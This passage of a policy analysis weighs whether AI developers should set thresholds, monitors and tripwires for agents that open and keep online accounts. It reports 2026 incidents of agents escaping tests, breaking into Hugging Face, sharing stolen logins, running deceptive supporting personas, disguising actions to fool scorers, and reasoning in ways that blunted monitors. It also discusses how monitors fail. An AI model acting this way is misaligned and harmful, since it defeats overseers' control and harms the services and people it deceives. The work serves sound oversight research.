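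Fake accounts alone fall far short on severity. The phone-number service that helped criminals create close to 50 million of them was linked to losses of about $5.8 million in Austria and Latvia. A threshold of even $100 billion is about 17,000 times that, and losses in other countries would hardly make up the difference. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but $1 billion is still about 170 times the known losses.

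Novelty is less clear-cut. Fraudsters could buy accounts in bulk long before 2021, so an agent that opens them adds little. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if the same kind of attacker could not have achieved it before, and in 2021 no agent could keep running after its principals tried to shut it down.

### The four steps against these tests

At step 1 a person supplies whatever the agent lacks, such as a phone number. An agent's ability to open an account this way creates hardly any path to severe harm, because the person could open the account without the agent. Anyone can measure the ability, but it is not a warning sign, since companies such as Cloudflare now design sign-ups to work this way. No safeguard at this step would be worthwhile.

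Step 2, opening an account alone, has done some damage. Malware from Mythos 5's PyPI account reached 15 systems and led to a break-in at a security company. But most of the harm came from the malicious code, and cybersecurity thresholds already cover the ability to write it. Step 2 is easy to measure, but Mythos 5 has completed it on real services, so a threshold here would come too late to serve as a warning. Even without a threshold, a developer can require a person's approval before an unattended agent signs up for anything.

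Step 3, keeping several accounts alive for weeks, is the first with its own path to severe harm, though the path is long. To keep running after its principal shuts it down, an agent needs accounts that the principal can't cancel. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers whether Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, might copy its weights to an outside server and then pay for or steal enough computing power to keep going. Anthropic thought that sustaining this undetected was near or beyond the model's limits. It also rated the potential for major or irreversible harm as low compared with most other dangers it examined, such as sabotage of safety research, and suggested that catching a model in the attempt might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add.

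That assessment dates from April 2026 and concerns an agent that has to move its own weights, which is harder than copying persona files. Anthropic expected that any escape attempt would most likely be an extreme way around an obstacle to finishing a task, and doubted that the model would hide it. The July incidents also began as ways around obstacles, though they were not escapes. Mythos 5 acted covertly in AISI's exercise, so Anthropic's doubt about covert behavior seems less reliable for later models.

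The main difficulty with step 3 is measuring it. Without a public test, nobody outside the developers can say whether today's models have passed that step. An eight-week test like the one described earlier would settle the question. If they had, it would be fairly clear that the response should be to withhold the weights and limit what unattended agents can reach.

Such a test gives more warning if the developer runs it more often. In Palisade's replication tests, success rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Suppose that agents' success rate at keeping accounts also rises from 6% to 81% in a year, at a steady rate, and that the developer sets its threshold at 50% with an early-warning mark at 20%. Its models would pass the early-warning mark after about two months and the threshold after about seven. A developer that tested every three months would notice at month three and have four months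 to prepare, while a developer that tested every six months would have only one month. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's history that it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed tests. It also admitted that its methods could not confidently predict how much further a model could grow before reaching a threshold.

The path to harm is most direct at step 4, where other people trust the agent's accounts. Jia Tan, a trusted contributor to xz-utils, nearly put a backdoor on a great many machines. But such an attack would probably fall under cybersecurity in a policy, and OpenAI's definition of ARA excludes any harm that relies on an ability OpenAI already tracks. Trust is also the hardest to test, because earning it involves real people and takes a long time. Maintainers and registries can respond better than an AI developer can, since they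 decide whose code to accept. Of the four steps, only step 3 is a serious candidate for a threshold.

### How the policies treat it

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was an if-then commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that it defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level. Other developers made similar promises, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share.

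The early policies covered replication. Pistillo and Stix listed the simpler skills that developers were watching in 2024 as steps towards dangerous autonomy. Anthropic's list included accumulating resources, surviving in the real world and deceiving people. OpenAI's included acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework divided autonomy into a model's ability to acquire resources and its ability to sustain extra copies of itself. Most of these skills could involve opening accounts, but none of the lists mentions accounts or identities.

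In April 2025 OpenAI split up its autonomy category. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards. It made autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) a Research Category, an area it studies because it might later deserve a threshold, because it had not yet worked out in enough detail how ARA would lead to severe harm. OpenAI's definition of ARA covers surviving, self-copying, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, along with enough illegal activity to cause severe harm, but again does not mention accounts. The only response OpenAI lists for ARA is to make it a Tracked Category.

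The same document treats "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, in a more useful way. The ability triggers no response by itself. If the model also has a dangerous level of skill in a Tracked Category, the listed response is a report on safeguards against the model acting on its own. A developer could likewise treat keeping accounts as something that matters mainly in a model that is already dangerous.

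Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. None mentions replication or online accounts. The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest. It depends partly on how much people rely on a system and how much access the system has to sensitive assets, so a model can cross it without becoming more capable if its owner gives it more access.

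OpenAI's newer framework has three tiers for loss of control, which it calls exploratory. The examples for the top tier include a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which would fit an agent that replaces its accounts faster than services ban them. But a top-tier model must also outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and an agent could maintain dozens of accounts long before it could do that.

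This framework is also OpenAI's public summary of how it meets the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It defines loss of control to include evading the controls of a developer or user, and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Registering under an invented name is not one of those crimes, but getting around a network block to register would presumably count as evading a control.

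Anthropic and OpenAI have started to rely less on fixed thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

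Test results on accounts could matter in such an argument even without a threshold. Without something like the eight-week test, a developer could not honestly argue that an escaped model would soon be stranded because it would lose track of its logins.

### Whether opening accounts is a precursor

Pistillo and Stix define a precursor more strictly than this reference does, as a "but for" skill without which the dangerous act is impossible. In their example, a burglar can't pick the lock of a vault without first being able to hold the tools. They adapted the idea from the event trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how accidents unfold.

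Opening accounts doesn't meet this stricter definition, because an agent can steal or borrow a server instead. Getting computing power from someone, by whatever means, does meet it. Managing passwords and keys comes close, because almost any agent that runs for months has to do it, whether it opened its accounts or stole them. A test of how well agents manage credentials may therefore give better warning of replication than a test of sign-ups, although a service would find that skill harder to observe.

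The definition of a precursor matters in practice because Pistillo and Stix want government AI institutes to hear about every precursor early. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has "high impact capabilities", but Pistillo and Stix consider even this too slow. If everything that might help an agent replicate counted as a precursor, the institutes would receive a report on every model that can fill in a web form. Limiting precursors to what is indispensable for replication would produce fewer reports and give the institutes more reason to read them.

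### Four options

The most demanding option is to make acquiring online identities a threshold of its own. A developer might promise that if a model reaches step 3 in the eight-week test, the developer will withhold the weights and let unattended agents open accounts only with a person's approval. The best argument for this is that a specific promise is easy to check and hard to evade. It would also take effect well before a threshold for full replication. For automated research, Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

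Alternatively, the ability to acquire online identities could be one component of an autonomy threshold, as acquiring resources was in 2024. An autonomous agent needs a place to run, a model and money all at once, so a developer that tests for the whole combination will raise fewer false alarms than one that reacts when an agent acquires a mailbox. This option requires an existing autonomy threshold, however. OpenAI's is still a research topic and Anthropic's current policy has none for replication, so the option would not yet commit either company to anything.

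A developer could instead monitor for acquired accounts as an indicator, with no automatic consequence. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) support something close to this in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. They use a list of warning signs that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapted from intelligence agencies' methods. They apply one of these signs, "unauthorized resource acquisition", to Mythos Preview's searches for credentials and its attempts to reach resources that its developer had deliberately made unavailable. An unrequested account would fit this sign just as well.

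Their main argument is that developers can't rely mainly on tests before release. In Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Monitoring a model in ordinary use also shows what it tends to do, which a capability threshold doesn't measure. But an indicator that doesn't require any action is easy to dismiss when a release is due. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing used by the company's new system at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors.

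The last option gives the ability no special status and only limits what agents can reach. OpenAI set a precedent with persuasion, which it removed from its framework in 2025 because the risks did not meet its criteria. It now handles those risks through usage rules and investigations of misuse. For accounts, the equivalent would be a network that blocks sign-up pages unless a person has approved the visit. The argument for this option is that access is the only factor people set directly, and a model with no route to the internet can't register anywhere, however skilled it is.

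Access limits work only if someone configures them correctly, and they were misconfigured in Anthropic's test. They can also delay work. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that ran code or used tools with internet access. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for more secure systems. A developer's limits also do not apply to a customer who runs an open model at home.

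### Which options survive the objections

The main objection to a threshold at step 2 is that it would burden many harmless users, because opening accounts is ordinary and useful, and a sign-up looks the same whatever the account is for. Usefulness alone doesn't rule out a threshold. OpenAI has one for cybersecurity, which defenders need, and maintains that reducing risk generally doesn't require making a model less capable. But in cybersecurity, harmful requests can look different from harmless ones, as a request to hack a bank does from a request to fix a bug. The objection is weaker at step 3 and hardly applies to an indicator, as long as the developer keeps a record of the accounts it authorised.

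Some models have already passed the lower steps, which rules out a threshold at step 1 or 2 but not at step 3. A developer that can't tell whether its model has passed step 3 could assume that it has. OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution" for thresholds it couldn't rule out. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the level 25 days later, on 1 September, so a developer that waited for certainty would have had no warning before then.

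A more serious problem is that an agent may not need to open accounts. If a model fails the eight-week test but can break into servers, its developer may wrongly conclude that it could not survive outside. Any threshold based only on accounts has this flaw. An autonomy threshold can avoid it by covering every way the agent could get a place to run. An indicator based on opened accounts will miss runs that use stolen accounts or none. Access limits work fairly well against these alternatives, because an agent on a machine with no internet connection can't use a stolen account or open a new one.

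Finally, a threshold that every model crosses can't help compare models, but its main purpose is to require safeguards, and if all the leading models are dangerous in some way, they all need them. However, developers' promises tend to weaken once their rivals have crossed the threshold too. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, though it must say so publicly and remain more protective than that rival. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the second unilaterally. A threshold for an ability as common as keeping online accounts would face this problem sooner than one for designing new pathogens.

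| Objection | Own threshold | Part of an autonomy threshold | Monitored indicator | Access limits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and useful | Survives only at step 3 or above | Survives | Survives if the developer knows which accounts it authorised | Survives if people can approve exceptions |
| Lower steps already passed | Survives only at step 3 or above | Survives | Survives | Survives |
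| Substitutes exist | Badly weakened | Survives if it counts every route | Weakened | Survives if the limits cover the whole network |
| Every model crosses it | Weakened | Survives for longer | Survives | Survives |

For models that run only on a developer's own systems or those of its customers, the best option is to combine the indicator with the access limits. The limits prevent most unauthorised accounts, and the indicator shows where they have failed. Neither requires a judgement of how capable a model is, so a developer can start using both now and, once it has an autonomy threshold, include the ability to acquire online identities in it.

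Open models are different because once a developer has published the weights, it can't see what accounts the model opens, cut off the model's access or take the weights back. The influence campaigns of 2026 reportedly ran on open models. The developer's last chance to act is before release, so it needs to know by then whether the model can keep accounts going. OpenAI already treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment. A threshold at step 3 that applied only to the decision to release weights would still face the objection about substitutes, but it would not affect the many people who just want an agent to open a mailbox.

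## Where to place tripwires

A tripwire works only if somebody can see the event that sets it off and act on it. There are five places where people might notice an agent acquiring an account, and each gives a different view of the event.

| Place | What is visible | What is not | Who can act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Every step, usually on imitation services | Rare behaviour, and how real services respond | The developer | Before any harm, if the test catches it |
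| Monitoring of running agents | Instructions, actions and often reasoning | Agents that somebody else runs | Whoever runs the agent | Seconds if the monitor can block, months if it only searches old logs |
| The service where the agent opens the account | Sign-up details, posts, logins | Whether a principal authorised the account | The service's security staff | Minutes to days |
| Suppliers of phone numbers, email, domains, payments and computing | Contact details, payments, volume | What the customer does elsewhere | The supplier | Minutes once it knows, longer where the rules require notice |
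| Incident reports | Most of the story, in hindsight | Cases that nobody noticed | Other developers, services and regulators | Days to months |

### Tests before release

Testing is the only one of the five that can catch a problem before the model reaches a real website. It is good at measuring what a model can do but much worse at finding what it does rarely. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends with an unauthorised account. A developer that makes 1,000 test runs has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance.

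Testers are more likely to see the behaviour if they choose situations that provoke it, but they have to think of those situations first. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. It has since added one to its tests.

Some models are also never released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to have no internet access got out of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model it had never intended to release. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests on its internal models too. A sensible deadline for these tests would be the day a model first gets tools and a network connection, whether or not anyone plans to release it.

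### Watching agents while they run

Whoever runs an agent is best placed to notice an account it shouldn't have, because they know what they told it to do and can check whether they authorised the account. But they have often looked too late or in the wrong place.

In the UK exercise, general network monitoring caught the unsanctioned activity only after three days, when it detected data leaving through an anonymity network. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the activity might have continued longer. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself and is now building one that can flag or block actions as they happen.

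OpenAI had more warnings. Its agents mostly used logins that they found exposed online instead of opening accounts, but the case is the most detailed public record of how a developer responds to alerts:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on an internal server for software packages, and some reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced this to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it.
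- On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, staff found an unauthorised account on it that an agent had created about nine days earlier. They took the server offline and fixed several weaknesses, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led staff to stop the evaluation. The next day they found evidence linking their agents to the Hugging Face break-in of 11 to 13 July.

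Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. But six days before the breach, OpenAI had found an account that an agent had made for itself and kept. Staff patched this as a security hole without asking what the agents were doing with the account, and the managers responsible for incidents did not see why the messages mattered. A rule requiring an explanation before any restart might have prevented the attack, though the agents later got out through a different flaw.

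OpenAI did have a system that reads its agents' work for signs of misalignment. In about five months, it reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. These figures offer limited reassurance because the monitoring concentrated on coding work, while the trouble started in research evaluations. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

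In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 old transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth, from January, because the scan had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those, because a person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

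That is fairly reassuring about the past, but the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A monitor that blocks actions is far more useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor them continuously and end any run that goes out of scope. This matters because a developer may see little of what happens on another organisation's machines. According to OpenAI (2026), the company learned of its model's part in the UK exercise on 3 August, six days after AISI stopped the runs.

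### Services and their suppliers

A service can notice an agent misbehaving before the developer does, even without knowing whose agent it is. During the UK exercise, GitHub suspended an account after the agent had used it to create several malicious projects. SC Media reports that the agent appealed. But suspension notices go to the account holder, in this case the agent, so AISI would have had to read the agent's mail to learn of the suspension.

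Hugging Face detected the break-in with a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could not tell which model was behind the attack, or even whether the model ran on a commercial service or on the attacker's own machines. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not suspect its own agents until 20 July.

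Safety filters on commercial AI models also delayed the response. Hugging Face's staff tried to use these models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but the filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open model on their own machines and finished in hours. Other services could avoid this delay by having such a model ready.

Suppliers usually see less. In the UK exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six companies that direct internet traffic to a chosen machine, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Neither iTnews nor OpenAI mentions a warning from any of them. Each company probably saw one ordinary new customer. Only AISI could see that one agent had made all six sign-ups, which is much stranger.

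Suppliers are better placed to respond than to raise the alarm. They can close a mailbox, a domain or a server once somebody tells them about it. A company that supplies the agent's model is an exception, because with every request it receives the text the agent is working on.

Watching only for new accounts would miss some of this activity. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents stored files in an account belonging to a customer of another company, using a login that was already exposed online. The agents didn't create an account, so a sign-up alarm would not have gone off.

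### Incident reports and the duty to make them

Reports arrive too late to stop the incident they describe, but they prompt other organisations to look for similar ones. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its tests, and Anthropic reported three incidents nine days later. iTnews reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 past transcripts for behaviour it might have missed.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI involved different failures, and that treating them as the same would lead to the wrong remedies. Better isolation could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking out and Anthropic's agents from using a connection left open by mistake. But AISI wanted its agents online, so it needed rules about what they could do there.

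Public records leave out much of what a study of acquired identities would need. The AI Incident Database's summary of the UK case mentions attempts to manipulate developers but no accounts. It also dates the start to 26 July, a day later than AISI does. A more useful entry would list each account, the service it was on, when it was opened and closed, who noticed it and whether anyone still has the password.

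Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that this duty begins once a model is on the market, so it may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. It more plausibly covers GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part, because OpenAI was selling that model. An unauthorised account that had harmed nobody would probably not count as a serious incident, so reports of such accounts would have to be voluntary.

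Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to go further and make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. In the United States, state officials have so far relied on investigations. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

### Why most alerts would be false

As earlier examples showed, most alerts can be false when bad runs are rare. The following example, also with invented numbers, compares two alert rules. A developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and in 100 of them the agent acquires an account and keeps it. A simple monitor raises an alert whenever an agent seems to have opened an account. It catches 95% of the real cases and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the other runs. A stricter monitor also requires that nobody authorised the account and that the account still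 works after the task. It catches 80% of the real cases and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of the other runs.

| Alert on | Real cases caught | False alarms | Total alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new account | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,100 | under 2% |
| An unauthorised account kept after the task | 80 | about 100 | about 180 | 44% |

If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take about 160 people working eight-hour days under the simple rule and about six under the stricter one. Even the stricter rule's 180 alerts a day may be too many. About 50 agent runs a week reach Anthropic's human reviewers after automated filtering, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own risk report. The stricter rule would produce about 25 times that many alerts a week.

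If the developer's list of authorised accounts is incomplete and the false-alarm rate is 0.05% instead of 0.01%, there are about 580 alerts a day, of which only 14% are correct.

The stricter rule misses 20 real cases a day instead of five, and it can't raise an alert until the task is over. That can be a long wait, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The two rules work better together. A new account could trigger an automatic check against the list while the agent pauses for a few seconds. The system would alert a person only if the account was missing from the list or still existed after the task ended.

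### Three sample tripwires

No developer has published tripwires for acquired accounts. The three below are suggestions, and each would go off at the first occurrence.

| Event | Level | Responder | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent finishes a task and keeps an account that it did not disclose and nobody authorised | One working account | The security team of whoever ran the agent | Cut off the agent's access within 30 minutes, close the account, tell the service, and search the model's other runs |
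| An agent passes a login to another run outside any tool meant for sharing | One login that another run can read | The security team and the person in charge of the runs | Pause every run that could have read it, cancel the login, and stop treating the results as independent |
| An agent uses a second persona to support the first | One supporting message | The security team if it runs the agent, otherwise the service | Stop the run, suspend both accounts, warn the people they contacted, and file an incident report |

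The 30-minute limit comes from a rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The evaluation on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but under the new rule, uncertainty about a serious alert is enough reason to pause. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

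In the Hugging Face case, the tripwire for shared logins would have gone off on 10 July, the day before the break-in, when an agent posted 14 users' logins on the agents' improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents eventually used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

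Pausing only the agent that posted the logins would have achieved little, because hundreds of others could read them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a secret key that earlier runs had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Some agents need to share logins for ordinary work, so this tripwire requires an approved place for sharing them.

The tripwire for supporting personas needs a fast response because the tactic can work on careful people. Demir, the student who warned that the code was malicious, told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts argued with him. Services will sometimes suspend honest users, since two colleagues in one office may sincerely support each other. Whoever runs the agent can be more certain, because they can see that the same run controls both accounts.

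### Misleading reasoning and missing records

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may fail to flag actions that the reasoning excuses. When Anthropic tried its offline monitor on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that if future models reason this way, developers could lose some of the oversight they depend on.

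Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, however. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the monitor would have raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and respond if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms. The tripwires above partly avoid the problem because they check whether an account exists and whether it is on the list, neither of which depends on the agent's reasons for opening it.

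The records may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, but they could also fool a security monitor reading the same transcripts. The Next Web reported that agents inside OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A tripwire should therefore use network records and the service's own logs, stored where the agent can't reach them.

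A monitor that raises no alerts may have found nothing, or it may be switched off. Anthropic's main monitor for agents covers only about half of the text they process, and the company acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable it. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking it found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a separate failure. The easiest precaution is to have a test agent open a harmless unauthorised account every week and see whether anyone responds.

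### Open models, privacy and tired reviewers

None of this monitoring covers someone who runs an open model on their own machine. In that case, only services, suppliers and incident reports can reveal the agent. A service might still notice two personas supporting each other, but it can't know whether the operator authorised them. It can close the accounts, but that doesn't stop the agent from running.

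Monitoring also intrudes on people's privacy, since an agent's transcript may contain its user's messages, documents and passwords. A tripwire for accounts can be less intrusive than a general monitor, because it needs a record of sign-ups and logins but rarely the content of the work. People would read the transcript only after an alert. AISI and Anthropic limited access in a similar way when they investigated the July incident. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, and a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Sharing sign-up records between services would be harder to justify, because most of the people in them would be ordinary customers.

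The last problem is reviewer fatigue. If 98% of alerts are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one is right 98% of the time. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training process, where reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A developer could also require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a random sample. The weekly test account would also show whether reviewers still investigate alerts they expect to be false.
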